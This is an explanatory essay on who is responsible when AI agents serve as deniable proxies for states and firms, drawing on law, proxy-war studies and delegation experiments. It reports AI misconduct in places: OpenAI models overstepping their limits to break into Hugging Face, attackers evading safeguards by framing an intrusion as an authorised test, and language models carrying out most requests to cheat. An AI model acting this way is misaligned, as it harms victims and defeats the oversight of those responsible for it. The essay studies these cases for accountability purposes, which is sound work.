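# Who Is Responsible When AI Agents Act as Deniable Proxies for States and Firms

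## Principals, AI agents and the kinds of attribution

States and companies often get things done through outsiders. A government that wants to weaken a rival may arm a militia or pay hackers instead of sending its own forces, and a company may leave awkward work to a consultant. A proxy is an actor outside the formal structure of a state or firm that does things the state or firm wants done. Its principal is the state, firm or person for whose purposes it acts. Principals use proxies for many reasons, including cost, skill and deniability. A principal has deniability when it can dispute its part in an act and nobody can refute the denial with evidence they can show to others.

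Software can now fill part of a proxy's role. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions itself. It can send messages, open accounts or break into a computer network, and it may leave little trace of who deployed it or what they asked it to do. If it does harm, someone has to determine who is responsible, and most of the ideas for doing so are older than computers.

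### What an AI agent is

An AI agent takes actions itself, whereas a chatbot produces text and a human decides what to do with it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a system that receives a task in ordinary language and carries out a sequence of actions to accomplish it. In this definition, a language model (the kind of AI model behind chatbots) decides which actions to take, in what order and how many, while the program is running. The person who gives the task does not specify the steps and may never learn what they were.

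According to *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), adding planning, memory and tools turns a language model into an agent. Planning means splitting a large task into smaller ones, and memory is external storage that the system can search. Tools are connections to websites and other software that let the system run a search, send an email or make a payment. An agent asked to arrange a holiday would compare destinations against a budget, draw up an itinerary and book the flights.

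Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They counted a system as an agent if it worked with little oversight, pursued high-level goals, changed things in the world through its tools, and could handle instructions that left a good deal out. In practice, it had to make at least three tool calls on its own without step-by-step directions. They note that words such as "pursue" and "choose" are shorthand for computation and don't imply anything like human intention, which is the safest way to read them.

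How far an agent runs unsupervised depends partly on human decisions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as the extent to which designers have built an agent to operate without its user's involvement. In the index, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asked for approval before sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout, while the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser went ahead without such approvals once a user had started it. So when an agent acts "on its own", a developer made that possible, and often an operator chose a setting that allowed it.

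### "Agent" in computing and in law

In computing, an agent is roughly anything that acts, and a program is called an agent if it directs itself, whereas in law an agent is a representative. Kolt quotes the standard American statement of the rules, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* of 2006, which defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another shall act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. An estate agent who sells a house for its owner is a typical example.

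By that definition an AI agent is not an agent. A comment in the *Restatement* classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", though it adds "at present", and Kolt lists scholars for and against changing this position. The practical reasons for it, according to *Agents Aren't Agents*, are that a program cannot make an agreement, own property or lose a licence. A buyer defrauded by an estate agent can sue both the estate agent and the seller, but a victim of an AI agent cannot sue the program and has to claim against a person, firm or state behind it.

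In law, a "principal" is the person whom a legal agent represents. The term is looser when used about AI agents and proxies, and does not imply a contract, consent or any legal relationship.

### The chain behind an AI agent

Several parties usually stand behind a single agent. The principal is the party that wants something done. The operator starts the agent and gives it its goal, and may be the principal or someone the principal pays. The model provider is the company that makes or hosts the AI model, which most operators reach over the internet through an account. Another company may own the servers that run the rest of the agent's software, and yet another may have written that software. *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that the model's trainers, the company hosting it, the developers who wrap it in a product and the user all shape what it does, which makes it hard to say whose instructions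 a given act reflects. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) raises the same difficulty and finds it worse when agents trigger one another's behaviour.

No one in the chain sees all of it. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, set out who can observe what:

- The operator controls the agent's goal, its tools and the machinery around it.
- The model provider sees the text that goes into and comes out of its model, and the account that sent it. It does not see what the agent then does in the world.
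- The victim sees the harmful messages or the intrusion, but neither the model nor the account.

In most cases, therefore, the information needed to link an act to an account exists, but it is split between two organisations. Chocron and colleagues think this gap is already familiar from human attackers, but that agents make it more pressing because they act at machine speed across many systems.

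Product design also makes attribution harder. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI, and six explicitly imitated the web traffic of a person using an ordinary browser. But most of the 30 relied on models from just three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the relevant records for commercial agents are probably kept in only a few places. An operator that runs a model on its own machines leaves no such records with anyone else.

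For Chocron and colleagues, too, attributing an agent means finding the operator who deployed it. If a state or firm has paid that operator, the payment will not appear in the model provider's logs, and someone has to connect the operator to the state or firm by other means.

### Two examples

Real incidents come with disputed facts. Two invented cases, with facts that stay fixed, make it easier to see what each legal idea does.

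In a hypothetical case, the intelligence service of state S pays a contractor, who gives an AI agent a one-sentence goal. The agent runs on a rented commercial model and on servers in state T. While pursuing the goal, it disables a hospital network in state V. No message from S mentions hospitals, and S denies any involvement.

In the **rival example**, a firm tells its AI sales agent to win back customers and asks for no reports. The agent spreads false claims about a rival under invented names.

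In the hospital example, S is the principal and the contractor is the operator. The firm in the rival example is both. That example resembles one that Chocron and colleagues imagine, in which an agent told to reduce customer losses discovers that guilt-laden messages cut cancellations and escalates to harassment. The facts in the hospital and rival examples leave open what the people at the top privately wanted or expected.

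### Responsibility, liability and accountability

Responsibility is the broadest of these words. Someone is responsible for a harm if they must answer for it by some moral, political or legal standard. Liability is narrower. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes it as legal responsibility for one's actions, and in practice, a court can punish a liable party or make them pay. The description is slightly too narrow, because under vicarious liability an employer may have to pay for a crash its driver caused, even if the employer was not at fault. International lawyers speak of a state's "responsibility" where a domestic court would mostly speak of liability.

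Accountability means that someone can call the responsible party to answer. A driver who dents a parked car and leaves is responsible and liable for the damage, but not accountable until someone finds out who was driving.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) offers a demanding definition of attribution for AI agents. It requires a reliable path, subject to due process, from an agent's action to a definite legal principal, so a probable culprit is not enough. The path has two links, from the action to the agent and from the agent to the principal, and either can fail on its own.

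*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how the second link breaks inside ordinary organisations, which it calls "principal attribution failure". Investigators know which agent did the harm but cannot trace it to an accountable person, because several people shared its login, because it served many users and nobody logged who had set which task, or because the identity system never tied the agent to an owner. The paper treats this as a gap in controls that mature technology can already close. That seems right for an organisation that wants to trace its agents, but a principal that values deniability does not want them traced, and a shared login helps it prevent that.

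### Technical, political and legal attribution

To attribute an act is to say whose it was, but people mean different things by this. Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025) distinguish three senses of attribution in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, a joint report by Chinese and European lawyers.

Technical attribution is the forensic work of identifying an operation's origin, methods and infrastructure. In the hospital example, V's investigators might trace the intrusion to the servers in T and, with the model provider's help, perhaps to the contractor's account. Political attribution is a public declaration of blame, as when V's foreign minister names S at a press conference. Such declarations often rest on intelligence or a reading of the political situation instead of legal standards of proof. Legal attribution means treating the conduct as a particular state's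 act under rules of law. The same idea exists in private law, where the issue in the rival example would be whether the agent's false claims count as the firm's own.

One kind of attribution can succeed where another fails. Flawless forensics may identify only the contractor, and a government may be confident enough to blame S in public but still lack a legal case. Chen and colleagues are clear that political attribution alone cannot justify countermeasures, the otherwise unlawful steps that a state may take in response to another state's wrong. Countermeasures require a prior wrongful act that is legally attributable to that other state. They add that AI complicates legal attribution in particular, because systems that run with little human intervention can obscure the human decision that lawyers have traditionally looked for.

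### The Articles on State Responsibility

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the rules for legal attribution to states in its Articles on State Responsibility, completed in 2001 and included in its *Report on the work of its fifty-third session* (2001). The UN General Assembly took note of the Articles in Resolution 56/83 that December. They are not a treaty, and their authority comes mostly from custom, meaning practice that states follow because they regard it as binding. Chen and colleagues find wide agreement among courts, states and scholars that Articles 4 to 11, which contain the attribution rules, reflect customary law. They cite a UN compilation that lists 392 references to the Articles in 163 cases between 2001 and January 2016. Whether any special attribution rules apply to cyber operations remains contested.

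Under Article 2 of the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state commits a wrongful act when an action or failure to act is both attributable to it and a breach of one of its international obligations. A warship crossing the open sea is acting for its state but normally breaches no obligation. If a private citizen smashes the windows of a foreign embassy, that is not his state's act unless an attribution rule makes it so, for instance because the state had effective control of that particular operation. V would therefore have to show that the attack on its hospitals was S's conduct and that it breached an obligation S owed to V.

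### Three situations that look alike from outside

The people running the hospital network in V see the same dead screens whatever S intended. At least three explanations fit what they see.

S may have ordered the harm in a conversation that left no record. Or its officers may have wanted results, suspected that the methods would be ugly, and arranged never to hear about them. Or S may have wanted something more limited, perhaps documents from a ministry, and the agent did something nobody had intended. The rival example has similar possibilities. A manager may have asked aloud for a smear campaign. Or the firm may not have asked for reports, either because it preferred not to read them or because nobody thought a sales agent needed watching.

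Chocron and colleagues distinguish intentional from unintentional harm and observe that the victim's evidence has the same gap in both cases. The two categories suit their purpose of tracing agents whose operators may or may not be trying to hide. But they count an operator as benign if it does not seek the harmful outcome, so a principal that arranged not to know can count as benign even if it is content with the result.

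An agent that does something its operator didn't intend can easily be mistaken for an attacker's tool. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an AI agent had broken into the company's systems. The company, which hosts AI models and datasets, did not yet know whose model the agent used. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had broken in during a test.

Even when an agent's source is known, people can dispute whether it went "astray". According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on obtaining the solution to their test, and had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the exercise. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* likewise describes an agent that pursued its objective far beyond what the researchers intended. On these accounts,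 the agent kept to its goal but overstepped limits that the people in charge had in mind, so saying it went astray is a claim about what they meant. A one-sentence goal is poor evidence of that. Better evidence would be what the principal said aloud, what it expected to happen and why it asked for no reports, but the principal holds most of that evidence.

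## What deniability is, and what it costs a principal

In the hospital example, S says it had nothing to do with the attack. Whether it can keep denying involvement credibly depends on what others can prove, so a principal that plans ahead will limit the evidence linking it to its proxy. A sponsor can do this by keeping its distance from a militia or a group of hackers, but it then has less say over what they do.

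### Deniability, secrecy, anonymity and innocence

Deniability depends on the evidence that others can show, and governments often know more than they can publish. If V's spies had recorded S's officers discussing the contractor, V might be certain of S's role and still refuse to release the recording, because that would reveal how V got it. S would then have deniability towards the public but not towards V. Deniability is therefore relative to an audience, and it lasts only until better evidence turns up.

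An operation is secret if outsiders don't know it happened, so there is nothing to deny. Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, a study of covert action, point out that an assassination cannot be secret in this sense because someone visibly dies. The state hides its sponsorship instead. An operation is anonymous if nobody knows who carried it out, but S doesn't need anonymity to have deniability. Even if V learns the contractor's name and address, S keeps its deniability as long as nobody can connect the contractor to S.

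Whether S is innocent depends on what it did, not on what anyone can prove. A guilty state may therefore have excellent deniability, while an innocent one may have very little if, for instance, a hacker it once employed attacks a hospital with tools it supplied. Chatham House's *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account* (2026) shows why outsiders struggle to tell guilt from innocence. Some hackers who serve Russia's interests have links to its military intelligence service, the GRU. The state indirectly sponsors or quietly tolerates others, and some merely share the Kremlin's aims. A Russian denial would be true of this last group, whose existence makes a false denial about the rest easier to believe.

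In 1948 a US National Security Council directive, NSC 10/2, defined covert operations as ones planned so that outsiders would see no sign of American responsibility. If someone uncovered an operation anyway, the government had to be able to "plausibly disclaim any responsibility". British officials drew a finer distinction in 1964, when their intelligence service and special forces were fighting "secret" wars in Yemen and Indonesia. In a document that Cormac and Aldrich quote, an operation was "untraceable" if Britain's hand "at best will not even be suspected and at worst cannot be proved". It was only "deniable" if Britain had probably connived at it and some arguable evidence pointed that way, but ministers thought it politically feasible to deny it in Parliament or at the United Nations. Deniability in this sense depended on a guess about how hard anyone would press the government.

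### Denying the state's role and denying the leader's

A government may deny that the state took part, or admit the state's role but deny that the president or prime minister knew. Gregory Treverton, who served on the US Senate's first intelligence committee, wrote that early covert action was designed to let the American government argue "that it, and failing that, at least the President, had not been involved" (quoted in Cormac and Aldrich).

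The two denials fail in different ways. Foreign governments mostly care whether the state was involved, and a captured adviser can prove that it was. Voters and legislators also want to know who gave the order, which perhaps only a few people in the capital know. After major inquiries into the CIA, Congress made it harder for presidents to claim ignorance by requiring them to report covert actions in a formal "finding".

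A leader's ignorance usually makes little difference in international law, because the official acts of an intelligence service are the state's acts regardless of who knew about them. Ignorance may matter more in a company. Once someone traces the false claims in the rival example, the firm can hardly deny that its software posted them, but its directors can still say they did not know.

### Why sponsors use proxies, and what goes wrong

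Political scientists often analyse proxy war with principal-agent theory, a general account of what happens when one party acts through another. In this theory, the "agent" is whoever does the work, so "proxy" is clearer here.

*The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations* (Salehyan, 2010) describes what a sponsor gains by funding rebels in a rival's territory. The sponsor loses none of its own soldiers, and so avoids war-weariness at home. The rebels know the terrain and look less like invaders. Other governments also tend to condemn support for rebels less strongly than an invasion, partly because they cannot be sure who directed what. Only this last advantage has much to do with deniability, so the use of a proxy is weak evidence that the sponsor had something to hide. Proxies also have a legal attraction, because few rules of international law are directed at non-state actors. Chatham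 House reports that their activities have been described as a "normative safe zone".

States often use proxies. Salehyan uses a dataset of 285 rebel groups active since 1945, of which 134 had an explicit or widely accepted link with a foreign government and another 30 had an alleged one. Sixty-six countries had backed at least one group. These figures don't measure how often deniability succeeds, because the dataset would count a group with a perfectly hidden sponsor as having none.

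Sponsors face two problems. Before the deal, they cannot tell how competent or reliable a proxy is, a problem known as adverse selection. Afterwards the proxy, which knows more about its own conduct than the sponsor does, may do less than it promised or something the sponsor never wanted. Salehyan calls this agency slack. Jordan hosted Palestinian fighters in the 1960s, and they launched unauthorised raids that brought Israeli reprisals on Jordan. They also set up checkpoints and collected "taxes", and in 1970 the Jordanian government moved to expel them by force. Rwanda armed Laurent Kabila's rebels, who overthrew the government of Zaire. Kabila then threw out his Rwandan advisers and began arming Rwanda's enemies.

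Byman and Kreps (2010), in *Agents of Destruction?*, apply principal-agent theory to states that sponsor terrorism. Their cases are Iran and Hizballah, Syria and various Palestinian groups, and the Taliban and al-Qaeda. Scholars normally study principal-agent problems to fix them, but Byman and Kreps look for weaknesses in these relationships that governments can use against terrorists.

A sponsor can keep a proxy under control by choosing one that shares its aims, training the leaders, sending advisers to watch them and cutting off supplies if they disobey. But most of these methods leave evidence for an investigator to find. Salehyan notes that advisers in the field can expose the sponsor if they are killed or captured.

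*Projecting Power* (Mannan, 2019) describes a US criminal complaint about Chosun Expo, a North Korean company that did ordinary programming for paying customers and also served as a front for state hacking. A political attaché monitored the employees. This monitoring gave North Korea control over its hackers, and in the complaint it also helps to tie the company to the state.

### Choosing between control and deniability

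Byman and Kreps saw loose control as a weakness for a sponsor. In *Indirect Governance at War*, Heinkelmann-Wild and Mehrl (2021) argue that sponsors often choose it. A "hands-on" sponsor trains the rebels, shelters them or sends its own personnel, and can punish disobedience, but everyone can see its involvement. A "hands-off" sponsor gives only things like money and weapons. It can deny its role more easily, but it can't take back the weapons if the rebels misuse them.

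Rwanda later took the first approach with another Congolese rebel group, the RCD, which fought under the supervision of Rwanda's army. The group had considerable military success, but Rwanda faced an international backlash, and most local people saw the rebels as an instrument of occupation. Sudan took the second approach with rebels in South Sudan. It could deny any involvement, but the rebels also used Sudan's weapons against rival ethnic groups, which Sudan had not wanted.

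Heinkelmann-Wild and Mehrl tested their argument with statistical models of rebel support around the world from 1975 to 2009. Sponsors were more likely to stay hands-off when they shared ethnic ties with the rebels or could choose among several groups, which suggests that common aims and competition can substitute for supervision. They also expected sponsors to take closer control in conflicts with long-term rivals, but found little evidence of it. To their surprise, more capable states were more likely to stay hands-off, which is hard to explain if loose control is simply a sign of weakness. They inferred the relationship from the kind of support a sponsor gave, so the study shows when sponsors stayed hands-off but not whether deniability was the reason.

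In *Friends with Benefits?*, Borghard (2014) finds that deniability also creates a problem inside the sponsor's own government. Leaders who want to keep their distance hand the proxy over to an intelligence agency. The agency gains resources from the relationship and wants it to continue, so the leader now has two parties to control. Borghard compares six alliances. In one, President Assad of Syria told Yasser Arafat in 1976 to break with his allies in Lebanon's civil war. Arafat, whose Fatah movement depended heavily on Syria, indicated that he would comply but then joined those allies anyway. Assad ended up sending in the Syrian army. In Angola, American covert aid to the UNITA rebels quadrupled in the late 1980s even though their leader kept obstructing American diplomacy.

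But some sponsors manage their proxies well. In 1971 India used Bangladeshi rebels to wear down Pakistan's army until Indian troops were ready to invade.

### Three relationships between states and hackers

Tim Maurer's book *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018), which Mannan reviews, describes similar choices in cyberspace. Maurer counts as a cyber proxy any intermediary that carries out or directly contributes to an offensive operation that a beneficiary knowingly enables, even if the beneficiary does so passively. He distinguishes three relationships, which shade into one another:

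- Under delegation, the state hands over a task and keeps close control. US Cyber Command requires its contractors' staff to be American citizens with top-secret clearance and forbids them to work remotely. Some sit in the same building as the officials they work for.
- Under orchestration, the state supports people who already share its goals. Iran's Revolutionary Guards took on hackers who were already politically motivated and gave them resources. Hackers acting for the Guards gained access to a small dam near New York City.
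- Sanctioning here means tolerating, not punishing. In 2007 Estonia moved a Soviet-era statue out of the centre of its capital despite Russian warnings, and a flood of internet traffic then cut Estonians off from banks, newspapers and government websites. A pro-Russian youth movement carried out the attack, and in Maurer's account the Russian government consciously overlooked it.

A state that only tolerates hackers has made no payment and given no order that anyone could discover, but it also has little say over their targets. The law also gives states a reason to keep their control loose. What Maurer calls orchestration falls below the level of control at which a group's acts are attributed to the state, a level that the International Court of Justice set high in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment.

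The hospital example doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories. S pays the contractor, as in delegation, but supervises the work barely more than Russia supervised the attack on Estonia.

### Whether deniability works

Cormac and Aldrich think that plausible deniability barely existed even in the Cold War. American newspapers reported on the CIA's training of Cuban exiles before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. In the 1980s, US senators toured the Afghan border to see a supposedly covert war. Cormac and Aldrich argue that the usual definitions confuse whether outsiders can see a state's involvement in an operation with whether the state acknowledges it. They describe the many operations that are visible but unacknowledged as cases of "implausible deniability".

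Cormac and Aldrich argue that states keep mounting such operations because a denial can be useful even if nobody believes it. It helps both sides avoid a wider war. When dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces in Syria in February 2018, the lack of official acknowledgement helped defuse the crisis. A state can also use an unconvincing denial to send a message. Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007 partly to show its resolve to Iran, which could work only if its denials were implausible. And because large alliances such as NATO decide slowly, a little remaining doubt can delay a response until the damage is done. Cormac and Aldrich also see dangers, including rumours that nobody can control and a greater risk of conflict in the long run.

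Their evidence comes largely from operations that became public, and they accept that some deniable ones may never have come to light. It is therefore good evidence that exposure need not ruin a covert operation, but it shows little about how often concealment succeeds. The phrase "implausible deniability" also stretches the meaning of "deniability". If everyone can prove what a state did, the state has lost its deniability in the strict sense and can only refuse to admit the act. That refusal may be enough in diplomacy, where other governments can choose not to press the point, but it would help much less in court, where a judge has to decide.

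In *Honing Cyber Attribution*, Canfil (2016) treats a cyber attack as worthwhile when it does the most damage at the least risk to the attacker. He objects that investigators, who tend to take sophisticated methods as a sign of state involvement, overlook states that outsource the work. A state accepts the trouble of an unruly proxy in return for a lower risk of blame. The same test suggests that proxies stop being worthwhile if investigators can routinely trace the hackers to the state that hired them, because the state no longer avoids blame.

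Investigators can sometimes trace a proxy to its principal. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) recounts that in August 2026 the US Justice Department seized internet domains used by a Chinese contractor group that the FBI calls QTFY. The group worked for a company whose clients included China's army and Ministry of State Security. But QTFY had been operating since May 2018, and the company's clients may well think that eight years of spying was worth the embarrassment of public exposure. Whether cyber proxies are still worth using depends on whether they are exposed, how soon, and what follows.

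### What changes when the proxy is an AI agent

An AI agent seems to free principals from the trade-off between control and deniability. Sponsors have to supervise proxies because proxies have interests of their own, and supervision leaves evidence. An AI agent has no such interests, and if it therefore needs no supervision, its principal can control it without leaving that evidence.

An AI agent largely lacks the interests that can turn a human proxy against its principal. It has no cause or kin to be loyal to, it can't change sides for money, and the police can't arrest it and offer it a deal. A principal can also test an agent many times under nearly the same conditions before deciding whether to use it, which no sponsor could do with a militia. This makes adverse selection less of a problem, though an agent may still behave differently in a real network than in a test.

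The agent still needs supervision. Salehyan defines agency slack as any action that departs from what the principal wants, whatever the reason. An agent that misreads its goal can damage its principal's plans as much as a greedy rebel commander can. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* (2026) describes several ways operators might lose control of AI agents that can run whole cyber campaigns. Design flaws could make a system drift from its objectives, several agents could interact in unexpected ways, or an adversary could subvert the system. To the principal, subversion would look much like defection, even though no one had paid the agent. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face overstepped their limits without interference from an adversary.

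A principal also needs to be able to call an operation off. According to Just Security, cyber operations between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation, in part because the people running them could pause, redirect or abort them. The contractor needs a channel to the agent to stop it once it is inside the hospital network, and V's investigators can look for that channel just as an army looks for foreign advisers. Attackers could instead install small AI models that make tactical decisions on the victim's machines without outside guidance. Investigators would then have less traffic to follow, but the operator would have fewer chances to intervene.

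Deleting the agent only partly protects deniability, because the contractor can wipe its own machines but not the model provider's logs or the traces in the victim's network. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent against roughly thirty targets and had automated 80 to 90 percent of the operation. The group had risked this exposure by using a commercial American product.

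An attacker can avoid that risk by using another model. Lee, of the Institute for Security and Technology, argues in a September 2026 opinion article that AI could change who can "see" the attacker. In Lee's view, operations that use Chinese models are harder to trace and stop than those that use models from Anthropic or OpenAI, because the Chinese companies do not report criminal misuse of their products.

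Lee's main example is an intrusion into Taiwanese government systems in July 2026, which the Israeli security firm Dream described as nearly autonomous. Up to eight AI agents worked for four days, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by calling the operation an authorised security test, and Dream could not determine which model they used. Lee also cites TeamT5, a Taiwanese firm, which found that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open-source models for some of the work.

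The Taiwanese intrusion supports part of the argument, since investigators who can't identify the model don't know which provider to ask for logs. But Dream still worked out how many agents had run, for how long and on what pretext. TeamT5 attributed attacks to state-affiliated groups even though the groups had used open models, so investigators can sometimes identify an attacker without a provider's logs.

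The nationality of the model may also matter less than Lee suggests. An open model from any country leaves no provider logs if attackers run it on their own machines. If attackers use a Chinese company's hosted service, logs may exist, but the Taiwanese government has little hope of obtaining them. For a principal in China, this is almost as good as having no logs.

AI agents help a principal by reducing the number of people who know about an operation. Just Security is concerned with campaigns that would now take tens of experienced hackers several months, and any of those hackers might talk. In the hospital example, however, the AI agent replaces only the contractor's staff. The contractor still knows that it took S's money and may one day have reasons to say so. S could run the agent itself, but then anyone who identified the operator would have found S's intelligence service.

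With an AI agent, the principal also exercises more of its control at the start, through the instructions, and written instructions are evidence. Suppose S had told the contractor to have the agent disable a ministry's network and stay away from hospitals. The hospitals would probably have been safer. But if V later found that instruction in a log, it would have proof that someone had planned an attack. The contractor's one-sentence goal gives V much less evidence, but it did nothing to keep the agent out of the hospitals.

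## How delegation to AI changes what people ask for

A principal may give a vague goal because it is in a hurry, or because it wants something wrong done without having to order it. The instruction looks the same in a log either way. Behavioural economists study the difference by changing one feature of a decision at a time, such as who makes it or who can see the result, and measuring how many people start to act selfishly or dishonestly.

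### Choosing not to know

In 2007 Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Xi Jason Kuang published an experiment on people who would rather not know how their choices affect others. As Spiekermann describes it in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (2013), one participant chose between two options. Option A paid the chooser $6 and a stranger $1, and option B paid each of them $5. Among choosers who could see all these figures, 74 percent gave up a dollar and took B.

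Other choosers saw only their own payoffs. They knew there was an even chance that A would hurt the stranger, as before, and an even chance that the stranger's two payoffs were swapped, which made A better for both. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44 percent never clicked, and 86 percent of those chose A, which paid them $6. Of those who clicked and found that A would hurt the stranger, only 25 percent chose it.

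This result has held up well. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed it with a double-blind experiment. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) pooled 14 studies of the same game, in which 1,492 of 3,332 participants, or 45 percent, avoided the information. The rate ranged from 16 to 73 percent across studies, so it depends heavily on the setting.

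Not everyone who stays ignorant is looking for an excuse. Grossman and Hua think inattention may explain a good part of the ignorance, and Spiekermann suggests that some people believe fairness requires a sacrifice only when they are certain that someone will be hurt. The default also affects how many people stay ignorant. In an earlier study by Grossman, ignorance was most common when participants had to ask for the information, less common when they had to choose one way or the other, and least common when they would see the information unless they declined it.

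### Letting someone else choose

People can also be selfish without choosing a selfish amount themselves, by hiring someone who will choose it for them. In three experiments reported in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), principals repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient, or hired others to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less from the hired delegates, and in many cases close to nothing. According to *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2022), these principals tended to pick whoever would give the least.

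Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured how much blame a principal escapes by delegating. They ran seven versions of a four-player game with 920 students in Zurich. Player A could split 20 points equally, or keep nine, give nine to player B and leave one for each of the two receivers. In some versions A could instead let B choose, and B gained as much as A from the unfair split. In most versions one of the receivers could then give up a point to take away up to seven points from the other players. They used these deductions to measure blame.

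A lost 4.27 points on average after choosing the unfair split directly, but only 1.31 if A delegated and B chose it. B then lost 3.96. Students evidently saw the advantage, because 17 percent of A players delegated when nobody could punish them and 56 percent did when somebody could. In a ten-round version, the share who delegated rose from 53 percent in the first five rounds to 66 percent in the last five, and the receivers never learned to blame A more.

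In another version, A could delegate only to a computerised die, which everyone knew would choose the unfair split 40 percent of the time. When the die chose that split, A lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 when A chose it directly. The die removed about a third of the blame, whereas a human delegate removed more than two-thirds. This suggests that delegating to a machine protects a principal from blame less than delegating to a person does, since observers have nobody else to punish. But a die pursues no goal and takes no actions of its own, so people may find it easier to blame an AI agent.

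Human delegates also responded to the threat of punishment. When receivers could punish, 12 of the 20 delegates who got to decide chose the fair split. When receivers could not, one of six did. The numbers are small, but they fit the obvious explanation that delegates had points to lose. An AI agent has nothing to lose, so a threat of punishment works only if the people behind the agent would face it.

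### Asking a machine to cheat

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments on what people ask for when they delegate to a machine. The participants were Americans recruited online.

In the basic task, a participant watched ten die rolls on a screen, reported each result, and earned one cent per point reported. Reporting more than the die showed was cheating. All participants saw the same ten rolls, totaling 35, so lying could earn a participant at most 25 extra cents.

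Some of the 597 participants in the first study reported the rolls themselves. The others had to let a simple program report for them, and they instructed it in one of three ways.

| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Explicit rules | Told the program which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training examples | Picked one of three sets of example reports: accurate, sometimes inflated, or always six | About 50% |
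| General goal | Set a seven-notch dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, with 801 participants, one group again reported the rolls themselves, while the other three groups could choose whether to delegate. Honesty rates among those who delegated were almost the same as in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how wrong cheating feels. Someone who writes a rule to report every roll of one as a six has to spell out a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can get the machine to misreport without telling it to. But they had not expected the drop from 95 to 75 percent among people who wrote rules. Vagueness can't explain that drop, because the rules were explicit. Some people seem to find it easier to lie through a machine even when they have to tell it exactly what to misreport.

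The 15 percent figure needs some care because only the notch at the far end of the dial counted as honest. A person who set the dial at random would have been counted as honest about 14 percent of the time (one in seven), while a person who picked a set of examples at random would have been counted as honest one time in three. Some of the gap between the methods may therefore come from the scoring. However, the main results held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported die rolls instead of these categories, and when the dial was relabelled. The direction of the effect looks solid, but its size is less certain.

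In the second study, about half of the participants delegated whichever method they had, although Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more would delegate when they could give vague instructions, since that offered better cover. People used vagueness when it was available but didn't visibly seek it out. The students in Zurich did seek cover, though in their game somebody could punish them.

### Who carries out a dishonest request

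People usually instruct AI agents in ordinary language, much as they would an employee. In the third study, 390 participants wrote short instructions for the die task, one for a human delegate and one for a language model. Participants said they had meant about 25 percent of the instructions to ask for cheating, a far smaller share than with the dial. Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans.

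Independent readers put the figure at 40 percent because they read more of the instructions as requests to cheat a little. Some of the difference may come from instructions that only hinted at cheating. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the delegate to do what it thought was right but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

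The human and machine delegates behaved very differently. Köbis and colleagues asked 975 people to carry out the instructions, offering a bonus for doing what the principal had intended, and gave the same instructions to language models. They then repeated the exercise with a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and had to declare their income, knowing that 35 percent of the declared amount would go to the Red Cross.

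Across the two tasks, human delegates carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing could cost them their bonus. The models carried out about 95 percent in the die task and about 60 percent in the tax task. The wording of the requests does not explain the gap, because models still cheated when they received instructions meant for people, and many people still refused instructions meant for machines.

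In the tax task, principals asked for slightly more cheating from machines than from human delegates. On average, they intended machines to declare 82.9 percent of the income and human delegates to declare 85.0 percent.

Principals can also get dishonest work without asking for it, by choosing a dishonest delegate. In another experiment, participants saw each delegate's past reports before choosing a delegate. They preferred dishonest delegates, whether human or machine, but were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A firm that buys whichever sales software brings in the most customers could be doing something similar, perhaps without knowing how the software gets its results.

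A principal who works through people therefore risks their refusal. In the hospital example, the AI agent replaces the contractor's staff, some of whom might have refused to attack a hospital. But the human delegates in these experiments were anonymous strangers who stood to lose a dollar at most. Employees who fear for their jobs may obey more often, which would narrow the gap between people and machines.

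### Warnings and newer models

Köbis and colleagues also tested whether warnings would stop the models from cheating. The mildest was a general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity. A second stated that misreporting die rolls is dishonest, and a third forbade misreporting under any circumstances. They placed each warning either in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to a model, or at the end of the participant's message.

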